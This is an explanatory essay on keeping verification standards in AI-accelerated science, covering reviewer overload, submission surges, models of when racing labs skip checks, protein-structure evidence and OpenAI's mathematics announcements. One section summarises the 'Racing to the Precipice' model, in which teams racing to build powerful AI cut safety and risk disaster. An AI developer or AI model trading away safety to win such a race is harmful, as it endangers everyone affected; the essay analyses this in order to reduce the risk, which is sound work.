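# Keeping verification standards for AI-accelerated science under competitive pressure

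## What counts as verification, and what AI has changed

In science, verification is any check that people make before relying on a finding and that could show it to be wrong. Proof checking, peer review, replication, clinical trials and regulatory review all qualify, because a finding can fail each of them. Checking that a manuscript fits the page limit does not qualify, because the result can't count against the finding. Every form of verification lets through some wrong findings, which are called false positives.

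A verification requirement is a rule or settled expectation that a finding must pass a stated check before anyone publishes, funds, sells or uses it. Most of today's requirements date from a time when people did nearly all research work. In AI-accelerated science, AI systems produce a large share of the hypotheses, proofs, designs, analyses or papers, and can do so faster than editors, reviewers and regulators can examine them.

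### The main forms of verification

Machine-checked proof is the strictest and narrowest form of verification. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain an error of reasoning. The program cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, so somebody still has to read the statement and the definitions. Few findings outside mathematics and software can be verified this way.

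In peer review, experts read a manuscript and judge whether its methods and evidence support its claims, and usually also whether it is new and important. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at *Organization Science*, a management journal. A managing editor checks for plagiarism and other basic problems, and a deputy editor then decides whether the paper deserves review. A senior editor closer to the subject makes the same decision again before volunteer reviewers write their reports. Conferences work to a fixed calendar. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, closed submissions for 2027 on November 2, 2026 and will notify authors on February 1, 2027. Reviewers can spot a gap in an argument or a badly chosen method, but they seldom rerun an analysis and are unlikely to detect carefully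 fabricated data.

In replication, a second team repeats the work to see whether it gets the same result. This can expose chance results and effects that depended on the conditions of one laboratory, but it is slow. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50 in about eight years, partly because the original papers left out details that the second team needed.

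For medicines, the decisive check is a clinical trial, in which researchers compare patients who receive a treatment with patients who do not, usually after assigning them at random. A pivotal trial is a controlled trial meant to supply the main evidence for approving a drug. Trials detect ineffective treatments and common harms, but most are too small to detect rare harms. In the regulatory review that follows, agency staff examine the trial data, the manufacturing and the proposed uses, and can refuse the product or ask for more evidence.

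| Form | Errors it can expose | Typical time and cost | Who sets the requirement | Who pays for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Steps that do not follow from the axioms and definitions | Minutes to hours of computing once a formal proof exists; writing one used to take experts months or years, and AI now does much of that work | Authors and laboratories, mostly by choice | Authors |
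| Peer review | Gaps in argument, unsuitable methods, overstated claims | About three months at STOC, often a year or more at journals that ask for several revisions; many unpaid expert hours | Editors and conference committees | Authors |
| Replication | Chance results, effects peculiar to one laboratory, some fabrication | Months to years; often about as much money as the original work | Occasionally a funder or journal, usually nobody | The second team, its funder and anyone waiting to build on the result |
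| Clinical trial | Lack of benefit, common harms | Several years, and often tens of millions of dollars for a pivotal trial | Legislators and drug regulators | The developer, and patients whom the drug would help |
| Regulatory review | Faulty analysis, missing data, manufacturing defects | Six to ten months on the ordinary timetable of the US Food and Drug Administration, plus a fee of several million dollars | Legislators and drug regulators | The developer, and patients whom the drug would help |

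People harmed by a delay usually know it. A company can estimate the sales it loses each month, and a doctoral student knows which job application went out without the paper. The people a check protects, such as patients who would have taken a harmful drug if a trial had not stopped it, mostly never find out. Complaints about a requirement therefore tend to come from the people it delays, whether or not the requirement is justified.

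### Why findings became cheaper to produce than to check

Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, used Prism, an OpenAI writing tool, to write up an experiment he had never performed. It took 54 seconds, according to a report by Elizabeth Gibney quoted in the blog post *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026). A reviewer of such a paper might spend hours on it and find nothing wrong, because the text may not reveal that the experiment never happened.

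Unreliable papers existed before AI, but *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that AI has made plausible ones easier to produce. Writing one used to take expertise, data and months of labour, which kept many unreliable papers from reaching an editor. Peer review could be fairly light because the effort required had already filtered out some of them. AI removes much of that effort, and Ma holds that checking papers has not become comparably easier.

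Ma's reason is that a quick look at a paper can show whether it is plausible but not whether it is valid. A specialist can often form a first view of whether a result is new or important from the abstract and a figure. To judge whether the claims hold, the specialist has to find each claim, locate the evidence for it, recover unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence supports the claim. Prose makes this harder because it puts interdependent claims in a single order and omits many of the links between them, so every reader has to reconstruct a structure that the author already worked out. On this account, a field can sustain checking only while the number of papers multiplied by the effort of checking each one stays within its capacity.

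A little arithmetic shows what the loss of the old filter does even when nobody relaxes anything. Let *w* be the share of incoming findings that are wrong and *m* the share of wrong findings that a check misses, and suppose for simplicity that all sound findings pass. The share of false positives among accepted findings is then

*wm* / (*wm* + 1 − *w*).

If one submission in five is wrong and a check misses one error in ten, about 2.4% of what passes is wrong. If easier production raises the share of wrong submissions to three in five, the same check, applied just as carefully, passes work of which about 13% is wrong. These inputs are invented, and nobody has good estimates of *w* for most fields. But a journal may become less reliable even if its editor is right that its standards have not changed.

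Ma did not measure either cost. The argument rests on reasoning and on benchmarks in which automated systems missed too many serious errors in manuscripts to serve as a filter, and such results go out of date fast because models improve quickly. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence on the other side, from an AI tool that comments on papers before their authors submit them. At ICML, a large machine-learning conference, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said that the tool had found significant gaps in the theory that took more than an hour to fix. However, the figure comes only from authors who chose to answer, and it does not measure how many errors the tool missed, which an editor would need to know before trusting it with a decision.

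The imbalance therefore depends on what checking involves. Where it involves reading and reasoning, AI can reduce the effort required, and in mathematics it already has. Where checking means waiting for cells to grow or for patients to get better or worse, AI can help with design, recruitment and analysis but can do much less to shorten the wait. An AI system can propose enough drug candidates in a week to occupy trial centres for decades.

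### How far submissions have risen

The longest series comes from arXiv, a public archive where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly count roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On October 1 the archive limited how often each person may submit, as a stopgap, but submissions that month still reached a new record of 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

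Conferences have seen sharper jumps. STOC's program committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that the conference received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. It reports that submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, most recently rose by 50% and 66% in a year, and that submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, went from 20,000 to 60,000. The committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for STOC 2027, and perhaps many more if it did nothing. It adopted new rules, including a limit of five papers per author, but the public list of submissions still had 1,665 entries in early November. The final number may be lower because, under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a recorded talk by November 16 counts as withdrawn.

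The STOC committee has 99 members. If each paper needs three readings, 1,665 papers come to about 50 readings per member, or roughly one every two days for three months. With 800 papers, each member would have had about 24. Outside reviewers do some of this reading, but they come from the same small field, and many have submissions of their own.

Counts like these do not separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as growth in the field, or show that the extra papers are bad. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that works done almost entirely by AI and comparable in quality to papers at major theory conferences are becoming more frequent. A correct paper takes at least as long to check as a wrong one.

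Gartenberg and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of AI, because they could see every submission to *Organization Science*, including those the journal rejected. As the journal's AI task force, they examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026, and used the detection program Pangram to estimate how much of each text an AI system had written. Submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 were 42% higher than from January 2022 to November 2023, about twice the rise during the COVID-19 pandemic. This comparison probably understates the change, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the earlier period therefore includes a year of its use. Papers with little or no AI writing became fewer over the period, so papers with more of it account for the whole increase. The shift was stronger at universities whose publishing had earlier moved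 towards an influential list of approved journals, which suggests that rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish matters as well as the tool.

The journal's own screening held up, but it took editors a lot of work. They rejected 43.7% of the papers with the least AI writing without sending them to reviewers, and 69.6% of those with the most. Invitations to revise went to 11.9% and 3.2% respectively. The gap in rejections before review persisted when Gartenberg and colleagues controlled for how readable the abstracts were, so editors seem to have been reacting to more than clumsy prose. Rejection is still only an editor's judgment, and Pangram detects AI writing but not AI used for analysis or coding. The study provides good evidence of the workload. In the most AI-written group alone, somebody had to assess and decline 329 papers, and the editors write that "the humans are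 getting tired."

### Telling a relaxed standard from a faster one

An institution under this kind of load will want to move faster, and different ways of doing so can look much the same from outside. One is to relax a standard, which means accepting findings on less evidence than before, whether by announcement or by habit. Two other changes are often also called relaxing a standard, and people who defend a requirement lose credibility when they treat all three alike.

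One is the removal of idle delay. A manuscript is no better tested after waiting six weeks for an editor to open it, so removing that wait loses no evidence. But some waits produce evidence. In a cancer trial, researchers need the months of follow-up to learn whether patients live longer, and a trial that stops early has less to report.

An institution may also replace a check with one meant to be better. Checking a long proof in Lean catches errors in the steps far more reliably than a referee reading line by line, who will tire and miss things. But the referee might also have noticed that the theorem was trivial or that its definitions did not match the field's. Whether the replacement is an improvement depends on which errors the old check caught and whether the new procedure or another step still catches them.

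A field accepts weaker evidence when a faster procedure misses errors that the slower one would have caught, so that *m* rises. This usually happens without anyone deciding to lower the standard. A reviewer with twice as many papers gives each one half the time, or has a chatbot write the report. *Flooded Zones Part 1* quotes an analysis in which Pangram's maker classed 21% of reviews at ICLR as fully AI-generated, and Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily AI-generated reviews at their journal focused more on theory and less on data. A journal whose reviews have weakened in this way still collects reports and sends decision letters. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, describes peer review under rising volume as degrading from the inside while "surface activity continues". An AI reviewer that found more errors than a tired expert would be a better check,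 and its speed would be no reason to object to it.

Competition rewards all of these changes because each shortens the wait. An author choosing between two journals of equal standing can see that one answers in a month and the other in six, but cannot easily tell why. Investors comparing laboratories and companies deciding which country's regulator to approach first have the same problem. An institution therefore gains submissions, investment or applications whether it got faster by finding a better check or by checking less closely. Its rivals then have to decide whether to keep a requirement that is losing them business, often before any error has come to light. Can a verification requirement survive when rivals gain by dropping it? Some requirements should be dropped, because the delay they cause does more harm than the errors they prevent would, but competition puts the same pressure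 on the requirements that people need.

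## Estimating how strongly a race rewards skipping checks

That pressure varies a great deal between fields, and a rough estimate of it needs only a few quantities. Suppose a laboratory has a result that it could announce today or check first. In a priority race, where credit or profit goes mainly to whoever announces first, checking leaves time for pre-emption, which means that a rival gets there in the meantime. Announcing at once risks a penalty if the result turns out to be wrong. The laboratory gains by releasing the result unchecked when

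*sV*(1 − e^(−*λt*)) > *pdL*.

The left side is the expected loss from waiting. *V* is the value of being first, *s* is the share of that value the laboratory loses if a rival wins, *λ* is the daily rate of pre-emption, and *t* is the number of days the check takes. The part in brackets is the chance that a rival wins before the check ends. The right side is the expected loss from skipping the check, where *p* is the chance that the result is wrong, *d* is the chance that somebody exposes the error, and *L* is the penalty.

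The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers in this example are invented. Let *V* = 100, *λ* = 0.02, *p* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5 and *L* = 300, so the expected penalty is 30.

| Share lost to a rival (*s*) | Days of checking (*t*) | Cost of waiting | Expected penalty | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30 | Release unchecked |
| 0.2 | 30 | 9 | 30 | Check |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 30 | Check |

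The laboratory's honesty and the penalty it faces are the same in all three rows. It checks in the second row because coming second still earns most of the credit, and in the third because the check takes only a day. If the winner takes all the credit, this laboratory will tolerate a check of up to about 18 days. The loss from waiting can never exceed *sV*, so with *s* below 0.3 the laboratory checks however many rivals it has.

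The rule assumes that the laboratory can repair any error it finds. If an error invalidates the finding, a laboratory that checks also gives up the credit it would have received if nobody had noticed. In the second row, this adds about 18 to what the laboratory gives up by waiting, which brings the total to 27 and makes the decision close. *L* includes only harm to the laboratory, not to patients or readers, so the rule can help predict what a laboratory will do but can't settle what it should do.

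### What losing a race costs

Structural biology offers unusually good measurements of some of these quantities. Scientists in the field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a public repository, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. Deposits stay confidential until release, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same protein before either structure is released, they were racing, and the release dates show which team lost. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

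The losing teams did better than scientific folklore suggests. Their papers were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published than the winners' papers, 88% of which were published, and 20% less likely to appear in one of ten leading journals. They received 21% fewer citations, or about 44% of the two papers' combined total. Winners had slightly stronger records to begin with, but those records predicted a citation advantage of only about 5%, and controlling for such differences hardly changed the results. If citations are a fair proxy for credit, *s* in this field was about 0.2.

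The penalty varied widely around the average. Losers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's lost no citations, while those eight months behind lost about half. Journals accounted for much of the penalty. Among races in which both papers reached ranked journals, the citation gap was 17%, and it shrank to 5% when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. Editors can therefore lower *s*, and *PLOS Biology* and *eLife* have tried to do so by announcing that they will consider papers that lost a race. Losing also reduced citations to scientists' later work, by 32% for those within seven years of their first publication and by 13% for more experienced colleagues, so a doctoral student may face a larger *s* than the head of the same laboratory.

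The winner's share of the citations also depended on reputation. A team with a strong record collected 66% when it beat a lesser-known team, but a lesser-known team collected only 47% when it beat one with a strong record.

Scientists act on what they expect to happen, and they expect pre-emption to be more common and more damaging than the data show. Hill and Stein asked 915 structural biologists to imagine having just completed a very promising project. On average, the biologists put the chance of pre-emption before publication at 27%, compared with 8% for similar cases in the data. They expected pre-emption to take away 59% of the citations, compared with at most 21% in the data. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of about 16% of a paper's credit from the biologists' estimates and less than 2% from the data. Part of this gap may come from definitions, because a biologist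 may count a loosely related paper as pre-emption, while the data include only closely similar proteins. Only about one in ten of the people invited responded, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. But the gap is roughly ninefold, and a funder or scientific society could probably narrow it just by publishing the real odds.

These figures, put into the rule, suggest that the race only weakly rewards skipping checks. If 8% of projects lose a race over about four months, a 30-day check carries a roughly 2% risk of losing. With *s* at 0.21, the expected penalty is about 0.4 on a scale where being first is worth 100. Using the scientists' own beliefs, it is about 4.5. The true figure is higher than 0.4, because the data leave out races that ended before the losing team had finished, but it would have to be many times higher to reach the penalty of 30 in the example. If structural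 biologists still hurry, the likely reason is that *pdL* is tiny, because they lose almost nothing by publishing a structure that is rough rather than plainly wrong.

### What racing did to protein structures

Researchers do hurry when they are in a race. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models the decision to hurry and tests the model on 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein in the Protein Data Bank.

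In the model, two scientists independently consider the same project. Each decides how much to invest in getting it started, which may fail, and then how long to let it mature. Quality, *Q*(*m*), rises with the maturation time *m*, but by less and less. Neither scientist can see how far the other has got. Each chooses *m* to maximise

e^(−*rm*) *P* *Q*(*m*) [*πθ*₁ + (1 − *π*)*θ*₂],

where *r* discounts later rewards, *P* is the project's potential, *π* is the chance of finishing first, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the credit weights for finishing first and second. Taking longer raises *Q* and lowers *π*. Scientists therefore stop sooner when the gap between *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ is wide, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, or when a rival is likely to have started at all.

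The model predicts that the most important projects will get the most rushed work, because scientists invest more to get into projects that promise more credit, and the added competition makes them hurry. Apart from attracting rivals, a project's potential does not affect how much anyone hurries, because it multiplies the whole expression.

To test this, Hill and Stein needed measurements that most fields lack. They estimated potential by predicting each structure's citations from facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They counted a project as part of a race if the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's came out. They measured maturation as the time from collecting X-ray data to depositing the structure, which leaves out the months spent growing crystals. Their quality index combined the resolution of the data,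 how well the model fit data that the scientists had set aside, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. The repository calculates or validates all three, so authors cannot exaggerate the quality of their own work.

They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. The high-potential ones were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of about 6%. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner than low-potential structures, which took about 1.8 years, and the high-potential structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Controlling for the size of the molecule, since important proteins might be harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only a tenth. A gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist.

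Stronger evidence that racing was responsible comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with covering as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other laboratories, and so had less to gain from being first. The two did about equally good work on low-potential proteins. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential, quality fell by 0.4 standard deviations more in the other laboratories than in the genomics groups. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate of racing's effect, because the genomics groups may also have raced a little. The comparison is imperfect because the genomics groups worked on smaller and less studied proteins.

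Those groups also deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, largely because they often didn't write a paper. The other laboratories evidently spent much of their time on work that didn't improve the structure. A short interval between collecting data and releasing a structure is therefore poor evidence of weak checking, and an institution that judges by speed alone may punish groups that checked their work properly.

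In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was very probably working on it and others that very probably nobody was. Those with a rival planned to submit after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, but their scores on a list of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, differed by only 3.4%. Competition also shortened the planned time to submission in every other field they surveyed and lowered the precaution score in nearly all of them. Respondents may be reluctant to admit that they would drop a check, and saying yes to a precaution does not show how carefully they would take it. The most likely interpretation is that competition makes checks less thorough more often than it eliminates them.

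Rough protein structures can delay later work. Designing a drug to fit a protein generally requires a structure with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or finer, and about 35% of the structures from laboratories outside the genomics groups were too coarse. Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but they usually had to grow new crystals and start over. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average.

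Hill and Stein estimate the cost of this repeated work at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the repository opened in 1971. The low figure is based on 18,963 repeat structures at $80,000 each, and the high figure on 54,816 at $160,000 each. The higher count includes repeats that were no better than the original, so the lower part of the range is more believable as a cost of racing. The estimate leaves out the cost of drugs delayed by a poor structure and the benefit of having a rough one early.

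Racing has not ruined the field. What's New Under the Sun's *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?*, a newsletter essay on an earlier draft of the study, points out that races cut working time only from about 1.9 years to 1.7. The essay also describes Michaël Bikard's study of 39 discoveries that academic and industry scientists made independently. Patents were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper than the industry paper on the same discovery. One biotechnology scientist told Bikard that industry results deserve more trust because a drug built on an error will fail. In the rule's terms, the company expects both *d* and *L* to be high and bears the penalty itself.

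Structural biologists once had a custom that kept *λ* low. A scientist who had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave the problem alone. This let the scientist take time over the stage where patience improved the result. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

### How methods worsen when nobody cheats

Standards can fall even if no scientist weighs costs against benefits. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat and never adjust their methods to suit their incentives. The laboratories differ in effort, meaning the rigour of their methods. At each step a laboratory may test a hypothesis, and one new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. Then an old laboratory closes, and one with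 a high publication score founds a new laboratory, which inherits the founder's methods with small random changes.

The simulation needs a link between rigour, speed and error. A laboratory with effort *e* starts a study at a given step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. If its chance of detecting a true effect is *W*, its chance of getting a positive result from a false hypothesis is

*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

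At the starting values, *W* = 0.8 and *e* = 75, the laboratory starts a study on 62.5% of steps, and 5% of false hypotheses test positive. At the lowest possible effort, *e* = 1, it starts a study on every step, and 67% of false hypotheses test positive.

A careless laboratory therefore runs 1.6 times as many studies as a careful one, but it publishes almost nine times as many new findings because a much larger share of its studies come out positive. About 88% of those findings are wrong, compared with 36% for the careful laboratory. Most of the careless laboratory's publishing advantage comes from journals accepting positive results and rejecting negative ones, rather than from the time it saves.

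With detection power held constant, average effort fell in the simulations and false findings increased. Replication did not prevent this, even when Smaldino and McElreath let laboratories publish every replication for half the credit of a new finding and set the penalty for a finding that failed to replicate at 100 times its original value. The share of studies that were replications rose from 1% to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. When they fixed the share at one half, effort fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

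They built a simpler comparison to find out why. With enough replication, careful laboratories scored higher on average than careless ones, but the highest scores still went to careless laboratories that had escaped detection by luck. In the full simulation, the highest-scoring laboratories produce the next generation. Raising *L* can therefore fail to protect a standard even when it makes carelessness worse on average, if jobs and grants go to the few people at the top and some of them are there because nobody caught them.

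The evidence that competition has made research methods worse is weaker than the argument that it would. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, covering social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, and it did not improve over that period. This is consistent with decades of advice having no effect while the rewards stayed the same. But their simulation predicts that methods get worse, whereas measured power stayed flat. The simulation also rewards only publications, while some real hiring committees read the work.

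### Races in which everyone bears the harm

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) show in *Racing to the Precipice* that making people who skip a check bear the full consequences of an error may not be enough to stop them from skipping it. Their model describes a race to build the first powerful AI, though they say it also fits other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *S* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *S*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *E* to each of the others, where *E* is "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival's success.

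Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *δ* raises a team's chance of winning by *δ*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *SE*. The cut also adds a risk *δ* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain, *SEδ*/*μ*, equal to the loss, *δ*/*n*, gives

*S* = *μ* / (*En*),

or full safety where this exceeds 1. With *μ* = 1 and *E* = 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and face an even chance of disaster. Five teams face an 80% chance. Halving the enmity lowers the risk for five teams to 60% and removes it entirely for two.

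Enmity plays the same role in this model as *s* does in the simple rule, since it measures how much a team loses when another team finishes first. A team in this model bears the full harm of a disaster and still cuts safety, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to its rivals. Reducing the loss from finishing behind can help in cases where a bigger penalty for a disaster would not.

More information about capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams, *E* = 1 and *μ* = 2, neither team takes any risk when capabilities are unknown. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. A funder can still tell scientists how rarely they lose races on average, which corrects an exaggerated fear, while keeping the rankings private so that leaders don't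 learn when the race is close.

Armstrong and colleagues offer no data, and their percentages depend on an arbitrary scale for capability. Their model is useful for judging whether each factor raises or lowers risk, but not for estimating the size of any real risk.

### Where AI-speed research breaks the assumptions

The simple rule holds the pace of research constant, but AI can speed up both the rivals and the check. The effect on the expected loss from waiting depends on the product *λt*. If rivals arrive ten times as fast and the check takes a tenth of the time, the loss in the first example stays at 45. If the check still takes 30 days, because cells have to grow or patients need follow-up, the loss rises to almost 100. AI therefore puts the most pressure on checks it cannot speed up. Sharing credit still helps in that case, because with *s* at 0.2 the loss cannot exceed 20 and the laboratory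 keeps checking.

The expected penalty can also fall when more papers are published, because readers have less time to look for errors in each one. If *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected penalty drops from 30 to 6. A laboratory that would lose only a fifth of the value by coming second, and so faces a waiting cost of 9, now gains by skipping the check, even though its own race has not changed. AI tools could raise *d* again by finding errors in published work, perhaps years after its release, and a laboratory that expected this would have more reason to check before publishing.

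Hill and Stein's model assumes that starting a project is hard and that quality comes from time spent, which suits a field in which people grow crystals. When a project consists mostly of computation, many teams can begin on the day a new AI system comes out. They will tend to finish close together, which in the model makes everyone stop sooner. But if another hour of computing adds most of the remaining quality, stopping sooner saves almost no time. Structural biology has also changed since 2018, when the data end. DeepMind's AlphaFold made a large advance in predicting protein structures by computer, as What's New Under the Sun mentions, so an *s* of 0.2 is a starting guess for the field today.

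In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, methods spread when existing laboratories started new ones, which takes much of a career in real life. A laboratory can copy an AI research workflow in an afternoon, so careless methods could take over a field much faster. Rigorous methods could too, if institutions rewarded them. Laboratories that share a workflow would also share its mistakes, so a replication that used the same workflow might repeat an error instead of exposing it.

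AI could also stop rigour from slowing research, but in this model most of the incentive to skip checks would remain if journals kept preferring positive results. Even if effort took no time, the careless laboratory would still publish more than five times as many new findings as the careful one, because its studies would come out positive far more often.

Armstrong and colleagues model a single race between teams with unrelated capabilities. Research groups that rent the same AI models may be close to equal, which corresponds to a small *μ* and more risk-taking. They also compete repeatedly, which can make restraint worthwhile under the conditions studied in the theory of repeated games. But most scientific errors hurt patients or later researchers rather than the racers, so a laboratory may have less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

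Someone who has to defend a particular requirement can estimate most of these quantities from existing records. A journal can measure how long its checks take, count how often a rival published first while a manuscript was under review, and compare citations to the first and second papers on the same result. The chance of exposure is harder to estimate because unnoticed errors leave no record. A journal would have to audit a random sample of its older papers and see how many of the errors it found had already been reported.

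## Seeing which checks give way in mathematics

Three announcements about mathematics that OpenAI made between October 2025 and September 2026 drew so much scrutiny that outsiders can largely tell who had checked what beforehand. This helps show which checks an author in a hurry would drop. A journal's records can't show that, though they can show how long its checking takes.

A referee who reads a proof makes several checks at once, so they look like a single standard. Under pressure, some are dropped before others, because some take hours and others take years.

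| Question | Who or what can answer it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Does each step follow from earlier ones? | Lean, once somebody has written the proof in it | Hours to days, when AI writes the formal proof |
| Does the formal statement express the intended theorem? | Experts who know the definitions | Minutes for a short statement, much longer for an intricate one |
| Is the result new, and whose ideas does it use? | A literature search, and people who work on the problem | Hours to weeks |
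| Can other mathematicians follow the argument and build on it? | Readers, referees and seminar audiences | Months to years |

The claim made for a valid proof can still be wrong, if somebody published the proof decades ago or if it proves something other than the advertised theorem. People find few errors in an argument they can't follow, though being readable doesn't make an argument correct. An author also decides whether outsiders can check for these problems before the announcement or only afterwards.

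### The Erdős problems and the unit distance conjecture

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reports that the model had in fact found answers that were already on the internet. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard list of Erdős problems, pointed out the mistake within days, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*. Weil later deleted the post.

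The claimed solutions were not new. Lean could not have caught the mistake, because it accepts any correct proof, old or new. One message to Bloom before posting would probably have caught it. There was no sign that a rival was about to announce the same solutions, so people evidently skip easy checks even without a race.

OpenAI prepared its next big claim more carefully. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a question Erdős asked in 1946, which is how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected the number to grow only slightly faster than *n*, and the model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he expected. Nine outside mathematicians checked the disproof, and Mentat reports that Bloom put his name to the paper verifying it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest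 math breakthrough yet* reports that the announcement came with comments from experts. One of them, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, judged that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to meriting publication in a top journal. OpenAI had solicited these comments, which makes them weaker than a journal's review, but people with reputations to lose had examined the argument before it was made public.

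Outside experts did not always get that much time. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes receiving the write-up of a different OpenAI result, which went beyond a theorem Yuen had proved in 2016. The news came out a couple of days later, before Yuen had read the write-up. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because there was said to be a Lean version, and expected to need some time to digest it.

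### The Navier–Stokes race

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time, an event called a singularity or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official problem has four versions, labeled A to D. A proof of A or B would show that the motion always stays smooth, while a proof of C or D would show that it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

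Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes an unusual method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed. They combined infinitely many layers of flow, each free of singularities, into a flow that has one. By 2023 they had used this method to produce a singularity for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But the outside force in their construction was too irregular for the prize, which requires a smooth one.

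Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on this for about a year, with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On August 15 they achieved a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by August 22 they had a proof that Lean accepted. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two planned to spend more time on a better write-up.

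OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's side of the chronology. On September 1, four days after it began training a new internal model, OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It then set groups of AI agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. About 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof of version C that also settled version D. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote the proof in Lean and verified it in 17 hours, about 16% of the 105-hour total.

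OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge on September 6. Word of their progress had leaked by then, and they decided to publish early. Just before midnight on September 7, Buckmaster announced three papers with Lean proofs and apologized for one of them, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". About 12 hours later, a week after its agents started, OpenAI announced its result and shared a write-up and the Lean proof.

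Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the output of OpenAI's whole effort would have cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI executives put the company's own cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

### The dispute over credit and contact

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing a rumour. OpenAI recognizes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force. The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI knew, whether it benefited from the pair's unpublished work, and how it treated Alpöge.

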